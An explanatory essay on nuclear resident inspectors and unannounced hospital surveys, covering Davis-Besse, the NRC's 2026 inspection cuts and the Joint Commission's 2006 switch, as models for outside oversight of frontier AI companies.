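# Resident inspectors and unannounced inspections as models for oversight inside AI developers

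## What are resident and unannounced inspections meant to catch?

Resident inspectors and unannounced inspections both let an overseer see how an organisation runs on an ordinary day. A resident inspector works for the regulator but is permanently based at the regulated site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear power, has resident inspectors at every operating reactor. In an unannounced inspection, the organisation gets no notice until the inspectors arrive. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals, made its hospital inspections unannounced in 2006. Proposals to put regulators or auditors inside the companies that build the most capable AI systems often use such regimes as a model.

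Both arrangements differ from the scheduled audit, whose date the organisation knows well in advance. *Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods*, a 2017 literature review by Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues for Australia's health-safety commission, reports that scheduled audits in health care can come with up to twelve months' notice. A short-notice inspection comes with a warning of hours or a few days. For example, a hospital might know that inspectors will visit some time between July and September, then get two days' notice of the exact date. An unannounced inspection comes without that final notice, though the hospital usually still knows the period, such as a given year, in which the visit must fall.

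### How often, and how predictably

People often confuse how frequently an inspector looks with whether the organisation can predict when, and the labels "resident" and "unannounced" mix the two. An unannounced survey every two or three years is hard to predict but rare. A resident inspector looks all the time, and everyone on site knows the inspector will be there on any given day, but not which room or logbook the inspector will pick.

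Air-quality monitoring in the United States is frequent but predictable. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring stations sample the air only every third, sixth or twelfth day, and it has long published the calendar for the coming year. A station on the six-day cycle takes about sixty samples a year, far more than the number of visits any auditor makes. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these stations on sampling days and on the days between. Particulate pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on sampling days. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and it was almost zero when the same county had recently had good air. Zou found no six-day pattern around stations that sample every day. Weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle or depend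 on legal limits, so avoidance is by far the most likely explanation.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) also found that fine-particle pollution was about 9 per cent higher on average when stations on a three-day cycle were off. It was about 4 per cent higher when stations that normally run daily were offline, which raises the possibility that some local agencies switch monitors off on days when they expect high pollution. The office added that these findings do not demonstrate malicious behaviour at any particular site. It advised the EPA to stop circulating the sampling calendar beyond the agencies and laboratories that need it and to screen stations against other pollution measurements, but it did not recommend more sampling days.

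Unannounced inspections don't always come as a surprise, either. In Las Vegas, health inspectors often check several kitchens in one casino or shopping mall during a single visit, so once they enter the first kitchen, staff in the others know to expect them. *Spoiled food and spoiled surprises* (Makofske, 2021) found that inspectors recorded more violations in the same kitchen when they inspected it first, and that the additional violations were mostly ones staff can fix quickly. Hinchcliff and colleagues mention that someone may also simply tip off the site beforehand.

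### What goes wrong with a date in the diary

A scheduled audit has two weaknesses. First, faults arise between visits. A safety valve that sticks the week after an annual audit can stay stuck for nearly a year before an auditor could notice. Second, the organisation prepares for the audit. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) call this "window dressing" in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, an economic model of inspection timing. The firm works hard as the date approaches, in order to pass, and has little reason to work hard just afterwards, when it knows nobody will be back for a while.

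Some preparation is harmless or even useful. Auditors examining how a hospital handles complaints need the records in order and the right people in the building, and Hinchcliff and colleagues conclude that announced visits remain indispensable for standards like this. Preparation becomes a problem when staff hide a fault or fix it only temporarily.

More frequent inspections shorten the time a fault can go undetected, while unannounced ones keep the inspected organization from preparing for the visit. Neither can replace the other, and an overseer with a fixed number of inspector-days may have to trade some frequency for surprise, or the reverse.

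### How long does a fault last?

We can illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers. Suppose inspectors visit every T months on average, and each visit has probability q of revealing a given fault. Across many faults, q is the detection rate, the share of existing faults that an inspector records. The fault starts at a random moment and lasts until an inspector finds it.

Take the fixed schedule first. On average the fault has half an interval to run before the next visit, T/2. It takes 1/q visits on average to find it, so after that next visit there are a further 1/q - 1 intervals to wait, each of length T. The average life of the fault is

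T/2 + T(1/q - 1) = T(1/q - 1/2).

Now let the visits be fully random, at the same average rate. A visit is equally likely at any moment, however recent the last one; *Statistical Constraints* (2014), a paper on scheduling problems, describes such a plan as "memoryless". The average wait for the next visit is now T, twice what it was. This looks wrong at first sight. But random visits leave some long gaps and some short ones, and a fault that starts at a random moment is more likely to start in a long gap, simply because long gaps take up more of the calendar. The average life becomes

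T + T(1/q - 1) = T/q.

Suppose inspectors visit every 12 months on average, either on a fixed schedule or at random. If preparation lowers a scheduled visit's chance of revealing a fault to 0.4, the fault lasts 24 months on average. Random visits that catch the organisation unprepared, with a 0.8 chance of revealing the fault, reduce that to 15 months. But if preparation hides nothing, scheduled visits also have a 0.8 chance, and the fault lasts 9 months on average, six months less than with random visits.

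Surprise visits work better than fixed dates only if preparation would hide enough of the faults that a surprise visit would reveal. With q at 0.8 for a surprise visit, the two schedules tie when notice lowers q to about 0.57, which means that preparation hides nearly three in ten of those faults. Whether real organisations hide that much is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a kitchen and a reactor.

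Frequent inspections can make up for a low chance of noticing a fault on each one. An inspector who looks every week, with a one-in-ten chance of noticing the fault each time, finds it after nine and a half weeks on average. This is the basic case for a resident inspector. The calculation optimistically assumes that each look is an independent chance to find the fault. An inspector who isn't trained to recognise a fault, or never opens the system that contains it, will miss it however often they look.

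Real regimes lie between the two extremes. Accreditation Canada, as Hinchcliff and colleagues describe it, gives hospitals a three-month window and no further notice, and the Joint Commission's unannounced surveys have come 18 to 36 months apart. If every date in that longer window is equally likely, a fault that starts at a random time waits 14 months on average for the next survey. The average wait would be 13.5 months with a fixed 27-month cycle, and 27 months with memoryless visits at the same average rate. A window like this therefore keeps much of the surprise while barely lengthening the average wait compared with a fixed cycle. The drawback is that a hospital knows no survey will come in the first 18 months after the last one.

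### Detection and deterrence

The calculations so far cover only the detection of existing faults. Inspection may also deter faults, so that fewer arise because the organisation expects inspectors to find them. Unpredictability has a value for deterrence that waiting times don't measure.

Varas and colleagues model a firm that cares about its reputation and a regulator that publishes its inspection results. If the regulator mainly wants information, fixed periodic reviews are best. If it mainly wants the firm to keep making an effort, random inspections that are equally likely at every moment are best, because the firm can never safely slack off. A regulator that wants both should leave a firm alone for a set time after each inspection, then inspect some firms immediately and the rest at random times. These results depend on the set-up, though. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*,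 model firms that can also report their own breaches, and there predictable, periodic inspections achieve the most compliance.

In practice, detection and deterrence are hard to tell apart, because a change in the inspection regime usually affects both at once. The pandemic happened to separate them in Maricopa County, Arizona. In May 2020, the county's health inspectors replaced surprise visits with scheduled video calls for kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes. Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, compared these kitchens with others in the county where surprise visits continued.

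The video inspections recorded 41 per cent fewer violations. Some of that drop could come from what a phone camera fails to show, so Makofske also tracked five violations that a test, such as putting a thermometer in the food, reveals in either format. Those fell by 53 per cent, which suggests that detection fell because staff were fixing problems just before the call. When inspectors returned in person and unannounced, their first visits recorded 28 per cent more violations than before the switch to video. Makofske interprets the increase as lost deterrence, because kitchens had got used to appointments and become less careful. Hospitals and nursing homes also had a harder pandemic than most restaurants, which may explain part of the increase, but the timing is consistent with lost deterrence.

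### Why counting findings does not settle the matter

It would be convenient to compare regimes by their findings, the faults that inspectors record, and to prefer whichever produces more. The difficulty is that

findings = faults present × detection rate,

and an outsider sees only the left-hand side.

*Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) has a simple example in which the number of offenders falls in a straight line as the chance of detection rises. With 100 potential offenders, all offend if detection is impossible and none if it is certain. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, 80 offend and inspectors catch 16. If it is 80 per cent, 20 offend and inspectors again catch 16, so a lax regime and a strict one produce the same number of findings. Findings peak at 25, when the chance of detection is 50 per cent. An overseer who raises it from 50 to 80 per cent will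 see findings fall by more than a third while offending falls by more than half. Anyone who judged that overseer by the number of findings would conclude that inspection standards had slipped. An inspector whose pay depends on the count has a reason to stay on the lax side of the peak, where the same number of findings takes less work.

Inspectors can also record more violations when nothing about the organisation has changed. Makofske cites work by Jin and Lee on Florida restaurants, where inspectors began to carry handheld devices that reminded them what to look for. Recorded violations immediately rose 11 per cent, although the kitchens are very unlikely to have become dirtier overnight. Makofske also describes an experiment in which Duflo and colleagues doubled the frequency of environmental inspections at Indian factories. Citations increased, but average emissions did not change.

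A nuclear plant with a long list of recorded violations may be badly run, or it may just have an observant inspector. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, analysed more than a thousand NRC inspections with statistical models that account for this by allowing detection rates to differ between inspectors. The models also allow for violations that the inspector missed and violations that persist from one inspection to the next.

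Counts of faults are more informative when the sites being compared start out with the same faults, as they should on average if the sites that get advance notice are chosen at random. Even then, the difference in counts measures only detection in that round, not how people would behave once they had come to expect surprise visits. To study that, researchers need a measure of safety that doesn't depend on inspectors' records, like Zou's satellite data.

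### Why the question has come up for AI

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, change quickly between audits, while a nuclear reactor stays much the same from year to year. An AI developer may release several models in a year, adjust the safeguards on a model already in use, and let its staff work with a stronger model before the public knows about it. Its testing and approval procedures change too. An audit report from January may therefore describe a system that nobody is running by June, even if the company was honest and the auditor did good work. Proposals for embedded oversight respond to this problem by giving outsiders standing access to a company's staff, records and systems between formal audits.

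## How does the NRC's resident inspector programme work, and what has it caught and missed?

American reactor inspectors once worked much as visiting auditors do. They travelled to the plants from five regional offices and spent about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a review by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. They spent the rest at the office, preparing for inspections and evaluating the results.

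In June 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began a two-year trial in which two inspectors moved close to the reactors they inspected, covering four sites between them. After a 1977 study of the trial, the NRC's commissioners approved the idea, and the first permanent resident inspectors started work at 20 sites in 1978. The NRC wanted to know more about conditions in the plants, check for itself how staff and equipment performed, and respond better when something went wrong.

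The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 sped up the placement of resident inspectors. Every operating site had them by 1981, according to *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum, 2014), written by a former instructor at the NRC's training centre. Under *Task I.B.2* of the agency's post-accident action plan, inspectors were to do less paperwork and more direct observation. They would check, for example, whether a maintenance worker had used the wrong lubricant or whether someone had left an unauthorised wire bypassing a circuit.

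Today a site with one or two reactors has at least two residents, and a site with three reactors has three. The NRC had about 150 residents in 2022, some of them at fuel factories and construction sites. None may stay at one plant for more than seven years, a limit meant to protect their objectivity.

### What a resident does

Residents can go almost anywhere in the plant without an escort. Under section 50.70 of the NRC's regulations, the operator must give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have shown identification and gone through the usual security and radiation controls. When the NRC was drafting the rule in 1979, its staff agreed that residents could even escort colleagues.

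The same section requires the operator to make sure that its employees and contractors don't announce an inspector's arrival or presence to anyone else at the plant, unless the inspector asks them to. Without this rule, a guard at the gate could warn the control room, and the resident would face the same problem as the Las Vegas health inspectors, whose visit to one kitchen warned all the others. The rule can't stop staff from recognising an inspector they see every week.

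A typical day might start in the control room, where the resident reads the operators' log and watches the operators work. The resident then walks through parts of the plant to look at the equipment, and may observe a test or a repair. The resident also reads the plant's own fault reports to check whether staff have noticed and fixed problems. Plant workers can bring safety concerns to the resident in person. If there is an accident, the resident gives the NRC its first evaluation. According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* page, the residents' assessments go into public quarterly reports.

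Residents carry out most of the baseline inspections, the minimum set that every reactor receives whatever its record. They do many of these without telling the operator which activity they will watch. NRC's *Module 7*, an account of the inspection programme for an international review, gives a minimum of 50 hours of inspection between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., which is about 2 per cent of the 2,555 such hours in a year.

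Resident inspectors are based at the plant permanently, but they can observe it only part of the time. Before the recent cuts, the full baseline programme, including visiting inspectors, came to about 2,000 hours a year at a typical site. That would cover less than a quarter of the year even if no two inspectors ever worked at the same time. Plant staff also write several thousand fault reports a year. Residents therefore have to sample, and the NRC directs them to the equipment whose failure would do the most harm.

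### What the visiting specialists do

Even an observant inspector can't see some faults by walking around a plant, such as an error in a design calculation or a weakness in an emergency plan that nobody has yet had to use. The NRC sends specialists from its four regional offices to look for these. The specialists announce their visits in advance, whereas residents often don't announce what they will look at.

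The largest of the visits has been an engineering inspection in which six people spend 490 hours on one site, once every four years. Three narrower engineering inspections of 210 hours each take place in the years between, which brings the average to 280 hours a year. These figures come from *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper that the NRC's executive director for operations sent to its commissioners. The NRC model therefore combines broad, frequent and partly unpredictable inspection by residents with deep, infrequent and scheduled inspection by specialists, and any judgement of the model has to cover both.

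### How a finding changes the level of oversight

When inspectors discover a fault, they first decide whether it is more than minor. If it's minor, the operator still has to correct it, but it normally stays out of the inspection report. If it is more than minor, the NRC grades it by how much it added to the risk of an accident:

- green: very low safety significance
- white: low to moderate
- yellow: substantial
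- red: high

Every quarter the NRC combines these grades with performance indicators, figures the operator reports about itself, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. It then looks up its response in a table called the Action Matrix. A plant with only greens gets the baseline inspections, plus any needed for special operations such as replacing a steam generator. A plant with a white or worse also gets supplemental inspections, which range from a check of the operator's own analysis of what went wrong to an examination of the whole plant by a large team. Separately, a serious event can trigger a reactive inspection at very short notice.

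In a routine case from autumn 2000, resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio reported that a worker had failed to close a drain valve, which left an emergency feedwater pump out of service for about a week. The NRC (2000) graded the lapse green. The grade depends on how far a lapse raised the risk of an accident, so a careless act can be graded green if other equipment could have done the job.

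The NRC's grading system is meant to direct inspectors to the plants that most need them, and it saves a lot of effort if the grades are right. Davis-Besse was rated green, the best rating, in every category until March 2002, when workers found that boric acid had corroded a deep cavity in its reactor vessel head.

### The hole in the reactor head at Davis-Besse

The water that cools Davis-Besse's core contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The reactor vessel head, a carbon-steel lid more than six inches thick, closes the top of the vessel. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles pass through the lid, most of them for control rods. Some nozzles had cracked, and coolant was seeping out. When leaking coolant flashes to steam, it leaves dry crystals that barely affect steel. But if the acid stays in solution, it can eat away four inches of steel in a year.

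In March 2002, during a shutdown for refuelling, workers were repairing one of the cracked nozzles when it tipped to one side. The more than six inches of steel around it should have made this impossible. They found that the acid had dissolved a hole the size of a pineapple, through to the lid's stainless-steel lining. The lining was less than a third of an inch thick and was not designed to hold back the pressure. It had bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant, and the core would probably have melted if the back-up systems had also failed.

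GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes this as the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since Three Mile Island. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the lid would have held for another 2 to 13 months. Its inspection team concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years, and the plant had resident inspectors during that time.

The residents knew of several symptoms, including a change in the leak rate. Operators compare the coolant that should be in the system with the coolant that is there, then subtract the leaks they know about. Until mid-1998, the unexplained remainder at Davis-Besse was about 0.06 gallons a minute or less, but it then rose to as much as 0.8, mostly because of a faulty relief valve. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, repaired the valve in 1999, and NRC inspectors judged the repair effective. But the remainder settled at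 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, roughly two and a half to four times the old level. Nobody pursued the increase because the NRC's limit was one gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit.

Boric acid was also collecting in the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that houses the reactor. The air coolers there seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but staff cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. The radiation monitors' filters, which normally lasted a month, clogged hundreds of times and picked up dark particles of rust. NRC inspectors noted these problems in 1999 and called them a "distraction to plant personnel".

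A FirstEnergy official told investigators that, during the refuelling shutdown in spring 2000, he showed one of the two resident inspectors a report with pictures of rust-coloured boric acid on the reactor head. The resident told GAO that he didn't remember the pictures and wouldn't have thought them significant, because he hadn't known what rust and boric acid might mean together and assumed that FirstEnergy would deal with the head before restarting. The other resident didn't recall the report either, and said he would have relied on the company's plan to clean the head. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, completed in September 2002, concluded, however, that the senior resident did know about the deposits at the start of that shutdown, and neither told his supervisor nor followed up.

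FirstEnergy never finished the cleaning. Workers removed the equipment after the first day without consulting the engineer in charge, and one manager told the task force that the schedule was part of the reason they stopped. Company work orders still recorded the job as complete. FirstEnergy's quality auditors praised the "aggressive cleaning" of the head without looking at it or even at the video.

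### Why nobody acted

The main reason is that the people who saw the symptoms didn't understand them, although others at the plant and the NRC knew what boric acid could do. In 1998 it had dissolved nuts on a valve at Davis-Besse, one of them completely. In May 2001 an engineer there gave a talk on the lessons, one of which was that red or brown deposits mean serious corrosion. Some NRC staff knew of tests in which boric acid had eaten through steel at inches per year. Yet the regional inspector who oversaw work on the reactor head in 2000 hadn't heard of the NRC's bulletins and letters on boric acid, even though the agency sent out only about six such documents a year on all subjects.

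The residents' information didn't reach anyone who could interpret it. GAO reports that a resident told regional officials about conditions at the plant, but the region sent no extra inspectors. Regional staff passed information to headquarters informally, and only if they thought it important, so a technical specialist never heard about the rust. The branch chief in charge told the NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, that he had not known about the boric acid problems. The Inspector General noted in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004) that the agency had acknowledged an "institutional failure" in its reply.

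The grading system that the NRC introduced in spring 2000 made things worse, because inspectors could no longer discuss minor issues in their reports. Leakage below the limit counted as minor, so the symptoms that inspectors had written about in 1999 disappeared from later reports. At the same time, the NRC dropped its procedure for inspecting plants' corrosion-control programmes, which it had rarely found time to use. Senior staff also spent little time on Davis-Besse when they met to review the region's plants, because the agency regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer.

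The region was also short of staff. The post of senior project engineer for Davis-Besse was empty for almost all of the year from June 1997, and again from September 1999 to May 2000, which includes the shutdown when the photographs were taken. GAO was not sure that filling the vacancies would have made a difference. With more hours, inspectors who thought the rust was harmless would have seen more of it but still thought it harmless.

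The discovery began with a specialised examination prompted by cracks at another plant. In spring 2001, the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. That August, the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to examine theirs by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until Davis-Besse refuelled in spring 2002. NRC staff thought the plant satisfied only one of the five safety principles they were applying, and all six other reactors from the same manufacturer were found to have cracked nozzles. The staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down.

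The NRC never issued the shutdown order. Officials believed that they needed direct proof of a leak, which they could get only by shutting down the plant. They compromised with FirstEnergy on a shutdown date in mid-February 2002. GAO's consultants later found that the NRC had underestimated the risk of waiting, and that even its low estimate exceeded the level of risk it normally accepts. So even if a better-trained resident had raised the alarm in 2000, they might still have struggled to get the reactor closed.

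Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, including replacement power. The NRC's task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two (NRC, *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*). Inspectors got more training on boric acid, and operators had to examine their reactor heads more thoroughly. GAO also wanted the NRC to develop a way to detect early signs that an operator's approach to safety was getting worse. The NRC refused, arguing that this would draw it into managing the plants.

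Residents still had difficulty getting expert help. When the Inspector General surveyed them for a 2014 audit, only 52 per cent felt they received timely, high-quality technical support on regulatory questions, and a fifth said they couldn't easily identify whom to ask at headquarters. Lochbaum, who reports the survey, recalls teaching a new NRC recruit who had 30 years' experience of pressurised water reactors but whom the agency had put on the course for the other main type.

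### What the record of findings can tell us

Davis-Besse is a single well-known failure, which is little evidence of how often residents succeed. Successes are harder to count, because a fault that a resident spots early usually ends as a repair and a line in a quarterly report. Some faults are clearly easier to catch from inside. In 1987 the NRC discovered control-room staff asleep on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and ordered it to shut down, the only such order it had given to an operating plant by 2004. Whoever noticed first, an inspector in the plant at night can see sleeping operators, which an auditor of records would probably never detect.

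King's paper has the best available comparison of everyday inspection with team visits. One NRC procedure covers whether a plant finds and fixes its own problems. Inspectors applying it review fault reports routinely, look for trends twice a year, and follow up selected issues in depth each year, and a team visits every two years. Over ten years, inspectors recorded 972 findings under this procedure, more than under any other. Twelve were white, none of them from the team visits. King concludes that inspectors are more likely to discover significant problems in their daily work and annual follow-ups than during team visits.

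This is encouraging for residents, but it's weak evidence. If team visits accounted for one in ten white findings in the long run, the chance of seeing none in a batch of twelve would still be 0.9^12, or about 28 per cent. The paper also doesn't compare the hours spent on each kind of inspection here, and the "daily work" includes that of regional inspectors. At most, the figures suggest that team visits weren't the main source of serious findings about how plants handle their problems. They don't cover engineering teams, which look for different faults.

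Counts of green findings are even less reliable. The NRC's regions used to record very different numbers of them, and the gap peaked in 2013, when GAO published an analysis of the differences. The NRC responded with guidance and training on how to distinguish minor issues from green findings. From 2015 the regions' counts moved closer together and the number of green findings fell, partly for that reason.

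The pandemic offers a rough test of what happens when residents are on site less, because they worked partly from home in 2020 and 2021. Green findings were lowest in 2020, which King attributes to the disruption of inspections, and then rose until 2024 as inspection recovered. The NRC separates faults that its inspectors identify from "self-revealing" ones, which come to light because they affect equipment or operations. Findings by inspectors rose more after 2020 than self-revealing ones did, as we would expect if the faults were there all along and inspectors had been missing them.

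Still, findings by inspectors had been falling since 2015, and in 2019 the NRC rewrote its examples of minor issues. The pandemic disrupted specialists' visits as well. The episode makes it likely that inspectors find less when they are on site less, but it doesn't show how large the effect is or separate the residents' contribution from the specialists'.

Every operating plant in the United States has residents, so researchers can't compare plants with residents to similar plants without them. The period when only some sites had residents is little help, because the Three Mile Island accident happened in the middle of it and changed much else about how operators ran their reactors and how the NRC inspected them.

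### The 2026 cut in inspection hours

On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved the largest change to reactor inspection since the present system began in 2000. Together with changes from 2025 and planned cuts to security inspections, it reduces baseline inspection by an estimated 38 per cent. The pressure came from outside the agency. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, required the NRC to identify improvements to its inspections, and an executive order of May 2025 told it to reduce "unnecessary burdens". King's paper, known inside the agency as SECY-26-0014, contains the staff's proposal, with these hours per site per year:

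| Area | Before | Proposed | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | 348 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | 81 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 44 |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 138 |
| Performance indicators, problem resolution and events | 327 | 165 | 162 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | 773 |

*Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records two notable changes the commissioners made to the staff's proposals. The staff had wanted to abolish the regular team visit on problem resolution, the one with no white findings. The commissioners kept it, but with a smaller team, a narrower scope and a visit every three years. The staff had also proposed replacing the existing four-year cycle of engineering inspections with a single 175-hour inspection every year. The commissioners made it every three years, which cuts engineering inspection from an average of 280 hours a year to about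 58.

The case for the cut is that the plants have become safer. King reports that "precursors", events or conditions that could have been a step towards a serious accident, have fallen by about 60 per cent in 25 years. Unplanned reactor shutdowns since 2020 have run at roughly half the rate of 2000 to 2004. The average number of findings graded white or worse each year has been about 70 per cent lower since 2015 than before. Baseline hours had fallen by only 7 per cent.

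The figures for precursors and shutdowns are the strongest part of this, because they depend much less on what inspectors happen to notice. They are good evidence that American reactors have improved. It is less clear that the reactors will stay that way with much less inspection, since they improved while the NRC was inspecting them almost as much as ever. If inspection contributed to the improvement, the trend is a reason to keep inspection at that level. King attributes the improvement to changes such as better maintenance and extra safety equipment, and acknowledges that nobody can calculate from these trends how many hours of inspection a plant needs.

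The staff also proposed cutting or merging several procedures that produced few findings. This makes sense if the faults are rare. But a procedure can also produce few findings because operators take care over whatever they know inspectors will check, or because inspectors don't recognise the fault, which is why Davis-Besse had a clean record in 2001.

Under the new system, every plant will still have at least two resident inspectors, but their job will get broader. Their baseline work will shrink by a net 232 hours a year per site. The staff planned to use 40 to 80 of those hours on the new engineering inspection and about 60 on areas such as security and emergency planning, which regional specialists have mostly covered. That would leave roughly 90 to 130 hours for extra inspections and for filling gaps at other sites. The engineering inspection takes place only every third year, so more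 time will be left in most years. The commissioners ordered training for residents in the areas they are taking on. They also asked for a plan to move regional inspectors into licensing work as the agency shifts its resources to licensing.

The NRC is thus relying more on resident inspectors and less on visiting specialists. The findings on problem resolution give this shift some support. Davis-Besse is a warning against it, because the residents there had plenty of access but lacked the expertise to recognise the corrosion. Specialists from the region didn't recognise it either, so sending more of them would have helped only if they had known what to look for.

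King's own list of drawbacks includes several of these worries. Inspectors may miss some hidden faults without large teams to examine a plant's design in depth, and they may be slower to notice early signs of declining safety if they have fewer hours. More freedom over what to examine could also bring back inconsistencies between regions.

A second change, to what counts as a finding, may matter as much as the change in hours. Under the new criteria, a fault is more than minor only if it has had some actual impact, such as making a safety system unavailable. A fault that has only reduced a safety margin, or might make equipment less reliable in future, is minor. King argues that this will make grading more consistent, and operators must still correct minor faults. But the symptoms at Davis-Besse disappeared from inspection reports because they counted as minor, and the new threshold is higher.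 At least one senior official objected to the change in grading. The sign-off sheet shows that the signatory for Region III, the office that oversees Davis-Besse, did not concur. The NRC has kept the text of the objection private.

The higher threshold will also make the cut harder to evaluate. The NRC (2026) expects fewer green findings as a direct result, so a fall in findings after 2026 could come from safer plants, less inspection or the new definition. Precursors and unplanned shutdowns will still be comparable with earlier years. However, the new rules apply to every plant, so there will again be no similar American reactors under the old rules for comparison.

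The NRC plans to complete its review of the changes by December 2028, when the new regime will be less than three years old. The corrosion at Davis-Besse went unnoticed for longer than that. The commissioners have told staff that they can adjust the programme if safety declines significantly.

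## What changed when US hospital inspections became unannounced in 2006?

A hospital can go three years without a full inspection by the Joint Commission, so a lot depends on the few days when the surveyors are there. Until 2006, hospitals knew the dates in advance. The Joint Commission then stopped announcing them, but twenty years later federal officials were still complaining that hospitals often knew when to expect their accreditors.

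### How a private survey counts towards Medicare

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays only hospitals that meet its "conditions of participation". In 2004 there were 23 conditions, covering areas such as nursing, infection control and building safety. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has state agencies inspect hospitals against these conditions. A hospital can instead get accreditation from a private body that CMS has approved. CMS then "deems" the hospital to meet the conditions, and the state agency makes no routine visits (CMS, 2026).

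Most hospitals choose private accreditation. According to GAO's *Medicare* (2004), the Joint Commission accredited 82 per cent of the hospitals in Medicare in 2002, and those hospitals received about $98 billion of the $109 billion that Medicare spent on hospital care. The Joint Commission has competitors now, but in 2021 it still accredited about five in six of the hospitals that used an accreditor.

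An accreditor depends on the hospitals it inspects in a way that the NRC doesn't depend on reactor operators. Hospitals pay for their accreditation, as CMS notes in its *FY 2021 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2023), and a hospital that dislikes its accreditor can switch to another or go back to the state agency. In 2004 the American Hospital Association chose seven of the Joint Commission's 29 board members. CMS had little power over the Joint Commission because Congress had written its role into law in 1965 and only Congress could take that role away. Congress did so in 2008, four years after GAO suggested giving CMS more authority.

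### What the announced surveys missed

For most hospitals, the survey every three years was the only time the Joint Commission checked all its standards on site. The survey rarely put a hospital's accreditation at risk. Of the 1,524 hospitals it surveyed in 2003, the Joint Commission accredited 320 without asking for corrections and 1,191 with a list of improvements to make. It gave 13 conditional accreditation and issued no preliminary denials.

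From 1995, the Joint Commission also relied on hospitals to assess their own compliance with the fire code and draw up plans to correct any faults. If a hospital was keeping to a plan the Joint Commission had approved, surveyors didn't record the remaining faults.

CMS's main check was to have state surveyors reinspect a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditation survey. GAO analysed 500 of these reinspections from fiscal years 2000 to 2002. When state surveyors found that a hospital failed a whole condition of participation, which GAO calls a serious deficiency, CMS staff checked whether the Joint Commission had reported a comparable problem. They also judged whether the problem had probably existed during the Joint Commission's survey.

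State surveyors found serious deficiencies at 157 of the 500 hospitals. The Joint Commission had missed them at 123 of those hospitals, or 78 per cent. In total, it missed 167 of the 241 serious deficiencies, or 69 per cent. One hospital in Texas had failed to supervise outside nurses properly or to prepare and give drugs as the law required.

If the faults that state surveyors found were typical of all serious faults, the Joint Commission's detection rate was 31 per cent. The real rate could be lower, because both teams of inspectors were likely to notice the most obvious faults. It could also be higher if, as the Joint Commission argued, state surveyors interpreted the conditions differently and some of the disparity came from the time between the two visits.

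State surveyors were inconsistent. In California, Illinois and Ohio they found serious deficiencies in more than 45 per cent of their surveys, compared with less than 10 per cent in Florida and New York. In Louisiana, where they did at least 15 surveys, they found none. Hospitals probably don't differ that much between states, so some agencies must have been much stricter than others.

Advance notice can't explain many of the Joint Commission's misses. More than half, 87 of the 167, concerned the physical environment, which includes fire safety. At one hospital in Alabama, several exits had no emergency lighting, and nobody had carried out the annual sprinkler inspection. A hospital wouldn't install emergency lights for a survey and remove them afterwards, so the lights were almost certainly missing when the Joint Commission visited. The same surveyors could have missed the problem just as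 easily on a surprise visit.

The other 80 missed deficiencies concerned the quality of care, including nursing, infection control and drug handling. Advance notice could matter more here, because a hospital can bring in extra nurses for a week. We can't tell from GAO's figures how many of the 80 a surprise visit would have caught.

### The new survey

The Joint Commission introduced a new inspection method in January 2004 but still announced its visits. It had decided in 2003 to stop announcing them, and after pilots in 2004 and 2005, it made unannounced inspections its general practice in January 2006.

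The main new method was the "tracer", in which a surveyor picks a patient, usually a current one who has had complicated care, and retraces that patient's path through the hospital. For a patient with a broken hip, the surveyor might read the medical record, then go to the emergency department, the ward and the operating theatre to ask staff what they did. If something has gone wrong, the surveyor can check the records of similar patients to see whether the problem was isolated.

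Tracers make preparation harder even when the hospital knows the date. Staff can tidy a policy manual months ahead, but they don't know which patient the surveyor will choose. To help surveyors choose, a computer program uses data about the hospital to identify four or five areas that matter most for safety there.

Hospitals also had to assess themselves halfway between surveys. The Joint Commission didn't check whether these assessments were accurate, and a hospital could keep the results to itself if it confirmed that it had done the work. Alternatively, a hospital could pay for a short midway visit and have the surveyors report their findings only orally, so that someone suing the hospital would have no document to obtain.

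The Joint Commission had tried the new method at 18 hospitals in 2002 and 2003. It gave three of them conditional accreditation and two a preliminary denial. Together these were 28 per cent of the group, compared with less than 1 per cent of hospitals under the old method in 2003.

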